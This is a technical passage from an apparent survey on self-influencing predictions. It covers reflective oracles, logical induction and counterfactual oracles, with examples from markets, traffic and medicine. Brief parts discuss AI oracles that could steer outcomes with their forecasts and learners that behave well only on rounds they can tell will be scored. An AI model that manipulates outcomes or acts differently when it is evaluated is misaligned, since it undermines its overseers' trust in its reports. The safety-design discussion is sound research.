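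If an agent doesn't learn from its own actions, it needs some other way to find out how to act. In Ortega's main theorem, it learns from answers that the world provides. The world presents a series of questions, and a coin flip decides whether the world answers or the agent has to. The probabilities of the coin may depend on the past but not on the coming answer, and the agent doesn't know the result of the flip when it forms its prediction. If the world's answers are deterministic, the expected number of times that the agent's answer differs from the one the world would have given is at most

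r · ln(1/w)

Here w is the prior weight of the program that describes the world, and r is the maximum odds of the agent having to answer. If a fair coin decides whether the agent has to answer, and w is 2^(−100), the limit is about 69 wrong answers, however long the series runs. If the agent has to answer nine questions out of ten, the limit rises to about 624. If it has to answer all of them, the theorem gives no limit, because the agent never sees a correct answer.

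The guarantee can also fail if the agent can tell in advance when it will have to answer. Some programs answer correctly whenever the world reveals the answer but do something else when the agent has to answer. Revealed answers can't rule these programs out, and the agent's own answers don't count as evidence against them.

### When an agent's actions really are evidence

Ignoring one's own actions as evidence is a mistake if they share a cause with something else in the world. For example, two copies of the same program usually make the same choice in the same situation, so each copy's choice is good evidence about the other's. This link remains when the copies act because the shared program causes both choices, whereas in the box example the link between choice and prize depended on the expert's knowledge and disappeared when the predictor took over. Meulemans and colleagues designed their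 embedded agent to use evidence like that from the copies.

An agent that learns from its own actions needs hypotheses that can predict those actions correctly, and joint AIXI has none. Wyeth notes that a reflective oracle provides such hypotheses, because programs with access to the same oracle can compute the agent's actions.

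## Predictors that belong to their own hypothesis class

A predictor that is part of the world it learns about needs a hypothesis that describes its own calculations along with everything else. M has no such hypothesis, because no program can compute M's forecasts. More powerful hypotheses would help only if the predictor could weigh them without needing still more power itself. In 2015, researchers found a way to meet this condition, using a device that answers some questions at random.

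### Why a halting oracle only moves the problem

A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given ordinary program will ever finish. A program with access to one could identify which hypotheses will print nothing more, and so compute M's forecasts to any desired precision.

But a world that responds to these forecasts also contains a halting oracle, which can answer questions only about programs that don't use one. If the hypothesis class grows to include programs with halting oracles, its best predictor needs a stronger oracle that can answer questions about those programs. A world that responds to the new predictor then contains the stronger oracle, and the same problem recurs.

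In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) consider a less demanding device. It reports which bit a program outputs, and it may report either bit if the program never outputs one. Although this device doesn't have to detect endless loops, it still can't cover programs that use the device itself if its answers are deterministic. A program could query the device about its own output and then output the opposite of the reported bit. Such a program always finishes, so the device has to report its output correctly, but whichever bit the device reports, the program outputs the other.

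### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction with an oracle that deals in probabilities. The programs it covers can flip coins and consult the same oracle. A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if its answers meet two conditions:

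- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle always answers no.

In all other cases, the oracle may answer yes, answer no, or choose at random with some fixed probability. T's probabilities are those it has when run with this same oracle, so the oracle's answers must be consistent with the behavior they help cause.

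If T always finishes and outputs a bit, the oracle may give any answer only when T's probability of outputting 1 is exactly p. If T may run forever, this can happen over a range of p. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer yes if p is below 0.3 and no if p is above 0.5, but may give any answer in between. Kusum uses a stricter version, in which the answers switch from yes to no at a single value q, which is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5 in this example. Taking q as T's probability of outputting 1 and 1 − q as its probability of outputting 0 fills in the missing probability, so every hypothesis becomes a true probability distribution.

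### Two programs that ask about themselves

By a standard theorem of computability theory, a program can contain its own source code, so it can query the oracle about itself. Suppose a program queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

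If 1 − r were greater than one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes. Then r would be 1, and the program would never output 1. If 1 − r were less than one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, and the program would always output 1. Both cases contradict their starting assumption, so 1 − r must be one half. The oracle answers this question with a fair coin flip, and the program outputs each bit half the time.

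An obedient program makes the same query about itself but outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Let r be the probability that it outputs 1. The values 1 and 0 are both consistent, since the oracle is correct to always answer yes in the first case and no in the second. One half is also consistent, because the probability then equals the threshold and the oracle may answer yes or no with equal probability. A value such as 0.7 is impossible because the oracle would always have to answer yes, which would make r equal to 1. The definition therefore allows only 0, 1/2 and 1, and different reflective oracles can give different answers.

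Graphing the reaction function illustrates both results. For the contrarian program, the graph drops from 1 to 0 at one half without meeting the diagonal. Because the oracle's answer is unconstrained at exact equality, the graph gains a vertical segment that joins the two pieces, and the diagonal crosses this segment at one half. For the obedient program, the graph already meets the diagonal at 0 and 1, and the vertical segment adds a third intersection.

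This solution limits how the world can use a forecast. A program can compare the forecast with other numbers only through the oracle, which may answer at random when the numbers are equal. A person who reads "50 percent" on a screen can respond the same way every time, as Ismael's box does with its two colors. A program could also estimate the forecast by asking the oracle many questions, but if the forecast is exactly one half, the estimate will randomly come out slightly above or below it. An environment that outputs whichever bit the estimate rates less likely will then produce each bit half of the time, although anyone who saw the estimate could name the next bit. A reflective oracle makes the predictor's own probability right, but it doesn't guarantee that a published number will stay right once people read it.

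### Why reflective oracles exist

The existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues looks for a fixed point among pairs of infinite lists. One list gives the probability of a yes to every possible question. The other gives every program's probability of outputting 1. From any such pair, the proof derives new lists in two steps:

1. For each question, it compares the program's listed probability with p. The new probability of a yes is 1 if the listed probability is higher and 0 if it is lower. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
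2. For each program, it looks one step ahead in the computation and treats what remains to be done as another program on the list. If the step is a coin flip, the new probability is the average of the listed probabilities for the two ways of continuing. If the step is a question to the oracle, the average is weighted by the listed probability of a yes.

A pair of lists describes a reflective oracle if it is among the results derived from it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem can be used to show that such a pair exists. Brouwer's theorem can't, because it requires continuity and the first step has jumps. Kakutani's theorem allows several results for the same starting point, as long as those results form a convex set and the graph is closed. The rule for equal numbers satisfies both requirements. The proof uses a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions.

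Fallenstein and colleagues also connect these oracles to game theory. If several programs play a game and each uses the oracle to choose whichever of its two actions has the higher expected payoff, they play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. But a bank run can have two equilibria, so one reflective oracle would produce the run and another would prevent it.

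### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues give a search procedure that converges on one. It works with partial tables, which assign each of the first k questions on a fixed list a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2^(−k). To test a table, the procedure runs the programs in these questions for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and checks for violations of the two conditions.

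Programs that need more time, or that make queries outside the table, count as producing no output. The test can therefore miss violations, but it never rejects a table that closely matches a true reflective oracle. The procedure extends tables that pass and backtracks when every extension fails. Since a reflective oracle exists, at least one chain of tables can be extended forever.

The resulting oracle is limit computable, meaning that for every question, a program can produce guesses that converge on the right probability of a yes. However, no one can tell how close the current guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to data with more than two symbols.

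Leike and colleagues also prove that reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem, although the questions they answer seem at least as hard, because their random answers remove the necessary information. But no program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a deterministic program could compute the oracle's answer about its own behavior and then do the opposite. The oracle would have to give a definite answer about this program, and that answer would be wrong.

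In practice, a predictor would have to stop the search after a fixed time. An ordinary program could then contradict the predictor's forecasts, as with approximations of M.

### The reflective Solomonoff predictor

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor use a reflective oracle to build a version of Solomonoff's predictor. Each hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far, can consult the oracle, and outputs the next bit. The predictor is itself such a program.

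The construction first turns every program into one that always finishes. Suppose the oracle treats a program as outputting 1 with probability 0.6. The new program asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 0.5, and the oracle answers yes. A binary search continues with 0.75 (no), 0.625 (no), 0.5625 (yes) and so on. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answers are the binary digits of 0.6. After each answer, the new program flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, it outputs that answer's digit, and otherwise it asks the next question. It therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 + ... = 0.6.

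To predict the next bit, the predictor draws one of these programs at random, favoring short ones, and calculates the probability that the program would have produced the data so far. With that probability, it keeps the program and uses it to generate the next bit. Otherwise, it draws another program and repeats the process. Programs that fit the data are kept more often, in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule requires.

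The predictor converges on the true probabilities in every environment that a program with the oracle can simulate, including the one that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability. Whenever the forecast differs from one half in that environment, the next bit is certain and the forecast is off by more than one half. If the shortest program for the environment is 200 bits long, the usual bound limits the total expected squared error to about 69, apart from a constant. The expected number of such mistakes is then at most about 277.

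After the last of them, the forecast is always exactly one half, and the bits approach fair coin flips. Unlike with ordinary M, knowing the exact forecast doesn't help anyone predict the next bit.

### What one can gain by correcting the forecasts

Kusum proves that this kind of predictor has guarantees that M lacks. They all hold because any hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts also belongs to the predictor's hypothesis class. For example, suppose a rival forecaster copies the predictor's forecasts on most occasions and revises them on others. If a program of k bits describes the revisions, dominance limits the rival's total advantage in logarithmic loss to k bits plus a constant, however long the sequence. The program has to work with approximations of the forecasts, so its revisions can't change abruptly at an exact forecast such as one half.

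Kusum applies this to *incomplete models*, which are rules that describe only part of the data. For every possible past, the rule gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the probability of a 1. For example, a rule might say that the probability of a traffic jam is between 20 and 40 percent on the day after a jam, and leave it open on all other days by setting the limits to 0 and 100 percent. Let d be the distance between the forecast and the permitted range, which is zero if the forecast lies inside it. For every process that obeys the rule, computable or not,

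expected total of d² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · (K(l, u) + C)

Here K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program that computes both limits, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The bound has the same form as Solomonoff's, but it holds without a hypothesis about the rest of the data.

The proof compares the predictor with a rival that copies every forecast within the permitted range and moves every other forecast to the nearest limit. If the predictor's forecast for the day after a jam is 70 percent, the rival's is 40 percent. The rival's expected advantage on that day, in natural logarithms, is 0.192 if the true probability is 40 percent and 0.443 if it is 20 percent. In general, the advantage is at least 2d², where d is the distance from the predictor's forecast to the nearest limit. Here d is 0.3, so the advantage is at least 0.18. Since a program can compute the rival's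 forecasts from the rule and the predictor's forecasts, the rival's total advantage is bounded, and so is the total of d².

A rule that determines some bits exactly, like the copying rule that ordinary M can fail to learn, is a special case. For the reflective predictor, the bound on the squared errors grows only in proportion to the length of the rule, while Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound for normalized M grows exponentially. The same proof doesn't work for M, because no program can compute a rival that copies M's forecasts.

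The difference matters for Bauwens and Kuznetsov's sunrise example, in which the outputs of a black box alternate with a record of whether the sun has risen. A rival that always predicts a sunrise and otherwise copies the reflective predictor can gain only a limited advantage over it. The reflective predictor assigns each sunrise a probability as the box's outputs arrive, and the product of these probabilities therefore never falls below some positive number, whereas with normalized M the product can be zero. If the rule and the constant together take 20 bits, this positive number is about one in a million. As the days pass, the product for all remaining days approaches 1.

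Kusum's theorem also covers rules with randomness, such as a rule that every third bit is a 1 with probability 0.3. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether normalized M learns such rules, and that question is still open.

Conversely, Kusum constructs a reflective predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis in its class. After a sequence that consists of some number of 1s and then a 0, its forecast for the next bit is 1/3 + q/3, where q is a probability that one of the hypotheses assigns somewhere, so the forecast determines q. An actual sequence can have only one such beginning, so this encoding affects at most one forecast that the predictor makes in practice.

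### Calibration on every sequence

Kusum proves that the reflective predictor passes continuous calibration tests like Kakade and Foster's on every sequence, including those that respond to its forecasts. Each test's weights must be computable, and their total must grow without limit.

The proof shows that if the predictor had a lasting bias, a rival could use it to gain more than dominance allows. Suppose a 1 occurs on 40 percent of the days when the predictor assigns it a probability of 30 percent. A rival could assign 32.1 percent on those days and copy the predictor otherwise. Its average advantage per day would be small, but the total would reach about 127 bits after 10,000 such days and keep growing. Dominance rules out this unlimited growth, so the frequency must approach 30 percent.

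Kakade and Foster designed a forecasting rule to pass such tests, whereas the reflective predictor passes them because of dominance. Like every deterministic forecaster, the reflective predictor can still fail a test with a sharp boundary.

### Agents that predict their own actions

A reflective oracle can let programs that predict nothing influence the mixture's forecast. If a hypothesis never outputs anything, the oracle may still assign the hypothesis's missing probability to either bit. This influence is unwelcome because it has nothing to do with the data or with simplicity, but it doesn't prevent convergence.

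Meulemans and colleagues avoid this with the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about only a single mixture, such as whether the mixture's probability of a 1 after a given history is greater than p. The hypotheses in the mixture are programs that can consult this oracle, so they can describe worlds that contain users of the mixture. A program that stops producing output drops out of the mixture, as in M. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists and that it converges on the truth in every world that its hypotheses describe. They don't know whether a given prior has only one such inductor.

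Their inductor also has disadvantages. All its users must have the same prior, whereas a reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Before producing each bit, a program must also set a limit on how many queries it will make. This rules out planning over an infinite future, so the agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use the mixture to predict what they will do after that. As the mixture learns how they choose, these predictions improve, which can in effect extend their planning. But the standard proof of this effect requires a condition that mixtures of Solomonoff's kind do not meet. Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that plan further ahead as time goes on.

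Like joint AIXI, these agents predict and update on their own actions as well as their observations, and they treat an action they are considering as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues chose this evidential reasoning partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because current AI models are also trained to estimate conditional probabilities.

Suppose two copies of such an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 points and the other receives none. If an agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability c, cooperating has an expected value of 2c and defecting has an expected value of 3 − 2c. Cooperating has the higher expected value if c is above 75 percent. An agent that treats its own choice as an intervention would defect whatever it believed about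 its copy, because defecting earns one point more whichever choice the copy makes.

A preference for simple hypotheses gives more weight to a world with two copies of the same agent than to a world with two unrelated agents of similar complexity. The first world has a shorter description because one program can describe both copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior, the agent's actions always carry some information about its environment.

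Unlike joint AIXI, the embedded agents have a hypothesis that describes their own behavior correctly, so their predictions converge on the truth for the history that actually unfolds. Their predictions about actions they never take can stay wrong. Suppose both agents believe, wrongly, that if they cooperated, the other would defect. Both would then defect forever and observe exactly what they expected. Meulemans and colleagues define an equilibrium that allows this, in which every agent responds as well as it can to beliefs that its experience never contradicts.

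### Prices for sentences about future prices

Reflective oracles and inductors are uncomputable. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable method for a related task. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them at each time step, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Since the algorithm is a program, some of these sentences are about its own probabilities.

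Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence's probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A trading strategy exploits the prices if it earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A *logical inductor* is any series of prices that no strategy can exploit if a program can generate the strategy in polynomial time and its trades vary continuously with the prices.

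For each day n, there is a self-referential sentence: "The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents." Traders could profit by buying the sentence if its price were clearly below 80 cents, since it would then be true, or by selling it if the price were clearly above 80 cents, since it would then be false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

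A reflective oracle leads to the same number. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.8, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if the answer is yes. It must output 1 with probability exactly 0.8. The program's output is random, whereas each price in the market is a definite number, and anyone who computes it precisely enough knows whether the sentence is true.

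This also covers a contrarian environment, an ordinary program that outputs a 1 on day n only if the market's price for that event is below 50 cents. The market's prices approach 50 cents, and efficient traders can't beat them, but someone with enough computing power to calculate the exact price would win every bet.

Logical inductors also learn about their own prices. If an easily described series of sentences makes true claims about the day's prices, such as that a certain price is above 70 cents, the inductor comes to give these sentences probabilities near 1. This requires a small margin of error for prices very close to the stated threshold. The inductor's current price for a sentence also approaches the price it expects to set later, so in the long run it doesn't expect the price to move in a particular direction.

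A logical inductor can also predict observations if some sentences stand for bits about which the axioms imply nothing. Its limiting prices dominate M, but not vice versa. However, no program can tell how close the current prices are to their limits. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it converges. A logical inductor can set absurd prices on any finite number of days and still meet the definition.

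### What the constructions leave undecided

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They conclude that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. Logical induction provides a theory of this uncertainty, but its users cannot be sure that its guarantees have taken effect by the time of a particular forecast, such as tomorrow's.

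None of the definitions favors one consistent answer over another. Wyeth and colleagues describe the reflective oracle as selecting a fixed point that all players know, so the players need to share the same oracle. If two forecasters used different oracles, one might be certain that the obedient program outputs 1 and the other that it outputs 0. Which oracle the search procedure finds depends on the order in which it tries the partial tables, not on the effects of the answers. Logical induction has the same gap. A sentence that is true only if its own price is above 50 cents would be correctly priced near zero or near $1, and traders couldn't exploit either price.

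In the bank-run example, if a reflective Solomonoff predictor's forecasts reached depositors through the oracle, they would eventually stay close to the fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent, because the predictor's errors must go to zero. The theorem doesn't determine which fixed point the predictor would announce.

Even a unique fixed point can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that use a reflective oracle and treat their actions as interventions predict each other correctly, and both defect. Accurate beliefs about others also don't ensure good decisions in an unknown world. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth may forever avoid an action because it wrongly believes the action could do permanent damage, and so never find out that the belief is false.

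## Sealing the forecast until the event is settled

A reflective oracle would let a predictor represent its own influence on the data, but no one can build one. A simpler remedy is to remove the influence. A traffic service could write down its forecast for the evening, lock it away, and the next morning compare it with the evening's actual traffic. Drivers can't respond to a forecast they haven't seen, so the probability of a jam is the same whatever the service writes. The reaction function is then constant, and proper scoring rules again reward honest forecasts.

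A sealed forecast is private in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, which is stricter than the everyday one. If a single investor reads a forecast of a share price and trades on it, the trade can move the price. The forecast must therefore be kept from everyone who could affect the event until the event is over, which is too late for it to help anyone prepare.

Ordinary supervised learning has a similar seal during training, because the labels for past cases don't depend on the system's answers. As Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, this independence is lost if a system forecasts share prices and learns from prices that traders set after reading its forecasts.

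### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, found a way to keep the seal for scoring and still let people read most of the answers. They call their design a *counterfactual oracle*. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. With some small probability, an erasure event E occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close o was.
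3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its part in the round ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. If P(E) is the probability of erasure, the expected reward for the answer o is P(E) times the expected score in erased rounds. P(E) is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. With squared error as the penalty, the expected score in erased rounds is

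−(o − E(F|E))² − Var(F|E)

where E(F|E) is the expected value of F given erasure, and Var(F|E) is its variance. Because nobody reads o in an erased round, neither quantity depends on o. The best answer is therefore o = E(F|E), the value to expect if nobody reads the forecast.

The expert in the crowdfunding example gained by announcing 80 percent because the announcement made the campaigns more predictable. A counterfactual oracle can't gain this way, because its announcements affect events only in rounds where it gets no reward. Everitt and colleagues draw this as a diagram with two copies of the world, in which the oracle's answer influences the copy where people read it and the reward comes from the other copy.

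The design also removes the choice between several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose half of the banks in the newspaper example suffer a run when nobody has seen a forecast, so the best forecast is 50 percent. After the newspaper prints it, runs occur at 47.6 percent of the banks. Retraining on those outcomes would slowly lower the forecast to 10 percent, but a predictor that learns only from erased rounds stays at 50 percent.

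It matters that the random draw comes after the answer. Paul Christiano discusses a closely related training scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the learner can't predict which cases the trainers will score, those cases can't differ noticeably from the others, so good behavior on them carries over to the rest. This guarantee fails if the learner can recognize erased rounds in advance, just as Ortega's fails if the agent knows when it will have to answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post, describes erasure as simply selecting a case for training. It adds that people may look at the question while working out the correct answer, as long as they don't see the oracle's answer.

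A Bayesian predictor doesn't need the reward. Its operators can add a mark to the log for every erased round and ask for the probability of the next outcome given that mark. Conditioning on the mark gives the same result as intervening, because the random draw has no causes in common with the outcome. The difference between this forecast and the one for an unmarked round is the predicted effect of publication.

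### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people see it, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified the company, and it learned only from erased rounds.

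Company 20, for example, makes a profit of 6 when nobody sees the forecast. A fully trained network forecasts 6, and when people read this, the profit is 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · 6 = 7.8. Announcing 7.8 would also be wrong, because the profit would then rise to 8.88. A self-consistent forecast o must satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5.

The network's error went to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. More training wouldn't help, since the network was already right about the quantity it had learned to predict. In this example, the actual profit is always 1.3 times the published forecast. If all companies come up equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts levels off at about 19. That is a typical error of about 4.4, compared with an average profit of 12.5 when forecasts go unread.

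The experiment confirms the derivation, but it is a weak test because the network never received data from published rounds and so could not learn how readers respond.

### What the seal requires

Erasures have to actually happen, and the automatic system has to be able to score the erased forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. If they abandoned it whenever they had no forecast, there would be no result to score. A similar problem arises if users break the seal whenever a question is urgent, because the oracle then learns only from questions that aren't urgent.

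The reason a forecast goes unread can also affect the outcome it predicts. For example, a storm that cuts off the power might keep people from reading a traffic forecast, but it would also affect the traffic. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) therefore recommends that people commit in advance to ignoring the predictor's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The predictor can then calculate its forecast for the case where that number comes up, which need not be unusual in any other way.

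Another predictor can reopen the loop. Suppose investors consult two counterfactual oracles, A and B, about company 20 and respond to any answer they can see. Each oracle has its own random draw, which hides its answer in one round out of ten. When A's answer is hidden, investors can still read B's nine times out of ten. If both oracles give the same answer o, the average profit in the rounds that count for A is

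0.9 · (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.1 · 6 = 4.38 + 0.54o

The same holds for B. Sealing keeps each oracle's answer from affecting its own score, but the answer can still affect the other oracle's score. For both answers to be right in their own scored rounds, o has to be about 9.5, which is much closer to the self-consistent forecast of 10.5 than to 6, the profit when no forecast is read.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If a single draw hid both answers, the oracles would return to 6. But a commenter on the forum post about random selection pointed out that separate groups, each with its own stock market oracle, may not coordinate their draws. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that the imagined world should contain no other predictive AI models, or only ones that people ignore.

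Past announcements can also affect erased rounds. Drivers who have heard a forecast every morning for years may have learned which days are bad, and may avoid the bridge on those days even when no forecast is announced. The oracle then predicts traffic in a city that is used to forecasts, which could differ from traffic in a city that never had them.

### The price of rare erasures

If the operators erase fewer rounds, people get an answer more often, but the oracle learns more slowly. For a source with a 100-bit description, Solomonoff's bound limits M to about 3,466 expected errors larger than 0.1. If M sees only the outcomes of erased rounds, that limit applies only to those rounds. If the operators erase one round in a hundred at random, the limit for all rounds is a hundred times as high, or about 346,600, which is about 950 years of daily forecasts. This is a worst case, and most predictors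 would learn a simple pattern much sooner, but learning would still take about a hundred times as many rounds as it would if every round were erased.

One erasure can be used to score answers to many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle answer a list of questions in one round, and if the answers are hidden, its reward is the sum of their scores.

In medicine, doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment then makes high-risk patients look safer in the data. A new score fitted to these data will underestimate their risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggests a randomly chosen hold-out set of patients for whom no one calculates the score. It notes that this would work like a clinical trial and also measure the effect of using the score.

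Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large such a group should be. One of their examples is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors would treat the women in the holdout set according to the best practice available without a score, and statisticians would fit the next score to these women's outcomes. Using women who were scored but not treated isn't enough, because the score helped determine who went untreated.

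If n of N patients are in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose doctor uses a score fitted to n patients. A larger holdout set makes the score more accurate but leaves fewer patients to benefit from it. Suppose k₁ is 1 and k₂(n) is 0.5 + 50/n. With 100,000 patients, a holdout set of about 3,160 people, or 3 percent, minimizes the total cost. With a million patients, the best size rises to about 10,000 because more patients benefit from each improvement in the score, but that is only 1 percent of the population.

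Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues measure a score's excess cost against that of a score that is always exactly right. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a holdout set can keep the total excess cost in a population of N patients from growing faster than N^(2/3). At that rate, a population eight times as large would have about four times the excess cost. If statisticians never update the score, or keep refitting it to patients whose treatment it influenced, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to N.

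These patients go without a score so that it will be accurate for others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives can be worse, since they make the score inaccurate for everyone, but they accept that a holdout set is impossible where going without a score is unacceptable for even one patient. The score can also still affect patients in the holdout set, because doctors who have used it for years may learn how it behaves and apply the same reasoning to them. Assigning different doctors to patients with and without scores would reduce this problem.

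### Erasing the forecast only in a model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a version in which people can always read the answer. The oracle learns a model of the world from its observations. It makes a copy of the model in which the oracle's answer screen is always blank, and works out which answer would best predict events in that copy. It then displays this answer on the real screen.

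No one has to go without a forecast, but the oracle must now predict how people behave when they see no forecast, which it has never observed. In the company example, an oracle could learn from enough published forecasts that company 20 makes a profit of 4.2 + 0.6o after a forecast of o. But it couldn't tell from this formula that the profit is 6 when there is no forecast. Setting o to zero gives 4.2, which is the profit after people read a forecast of zero.

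Holtman acknowledges the problem and describes the random erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design as a form of exploration that solves it. He also suggests that records of times when the screen showed the answer to an unrelated question could substitute for the erasures, since that answer told people as little about the present question as a blank screen would. This works if people respond to an irrelevant answer as they would to a blank screen. The warning about other predictors still applies, since people in the model might turn to a second oracle whenever the first one's screen is blank.

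### Whether the answer describes the wrong world

Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. The person asking knows that reading the answer will make this condition false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world".

In the bridge example, a counterfactual oracle would announce an 80 percent chance of a jam, which is how often jams occur when drivers keep to their habits. The announcement lowers that frequency to 32 percent, so the forecast is 48 points too high for a driver who wants to know what to expect tonight. Heitzig concludes that a counterfactual design has to set aside questions about what will happen after people read the answer, and proposes answering those questions with a set of probabilities instead.

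Heitzig directs the objection partly at Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who want to build an AI system that estimates probabilities without having goals. In *The Scientist AI*, however, they word the question differently. During training, they would ask how likely an event would be if the system were to output q, for various values of q. Accurate answers would describe the reaction function f, including its value at the forecast people eventually read, and not just the unread world. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

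When a forecast serves as a warning, it is often most useful to know what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, the government introduces social distancing and infections stay low. Otherwise, it does nothing and infections rise. No public forecast of the number of infections can be right, but it is both true and useful to say that there will be many if the government doesn't act.

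Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make a similar case for risk scores. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent risk without treatment and a 10 percent risk with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. A self-consistent score might settle at 30 percent. It would be accurate because it would lead doctors to give a milder treatment that leaves the patient with a 30 percent risk. But a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know that the risk without it is 50 percent.

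This reply is strongest when the person who reads the forecast also controls the response. If only a city engineer learns that the bridge has an 80 percent chance of jamming, the engineer can open another lane. A driver who hears the same number on the radio has to guess how thousands of other listeners will respond, because the number doesn't account for their response. Even the engineer still needs an estimate of how much the extra lane would help, just as the doctor needs to know the 10 percent risk with treatment.

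Readers also need to know which kind of forecast they are getting. If the service broadcasts 80 percent every morning and the bridge jams on a third of evenings, listeners may decide the service is incompetent and stop responding, and the jams will return. The published record can't show that the warnings were right, so the service would have to point to the evenings after erasures, when the bridge jammed 80 percent of the time.

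## Restricting the questions, the answers and the environment

A sealed forecast can't influence its own score, but it describes a world in which nobody has read it. Other remedies let people read the forecast but limit its effects by restricting the questions people ask, the answers the predictor may give, how the world may react, or what the predictor knows about itself.

### Questions with the same best answer either way

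Publishing an oracle's answer can't change which of three towns will lie in the path of the next solar eclipse. But if the question is which of three shares will rise most next week, readers may buy the share the oracle names and push up its price.

Armstrong and O'Rourke define a property that distinguishes these cases. Let L be the list of possible answers, including a blank answer ∅, and let R(o′) be the oracle's reward for answer o′. The reward is *top answer preserving* if

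the o′ with the highest E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = the o′ with the highest E(R(o′))

The left side ranks the answers by how well each would have scored if the oracle had left its answer blank, while the right side ranks them by how well each scores when people read it.

Suppose shares A, B and C would rise by 5, 3 and 1 percent without an answer. The oracle earns 1 point for naming the best performer, half a point for the second and nothing for the third. If naming a share adds 1 percentage point to its rise, B would reach only 4 percent and C only 2. A performs best whichever share the oracle names, so the question passes, even though naming A moves its price. If naming a share adds 5 percentage points, B would rise by 8 percent and C by 6, both more than A's 5. Any answer then earns 1 point, and the oracle determines which share performs best.

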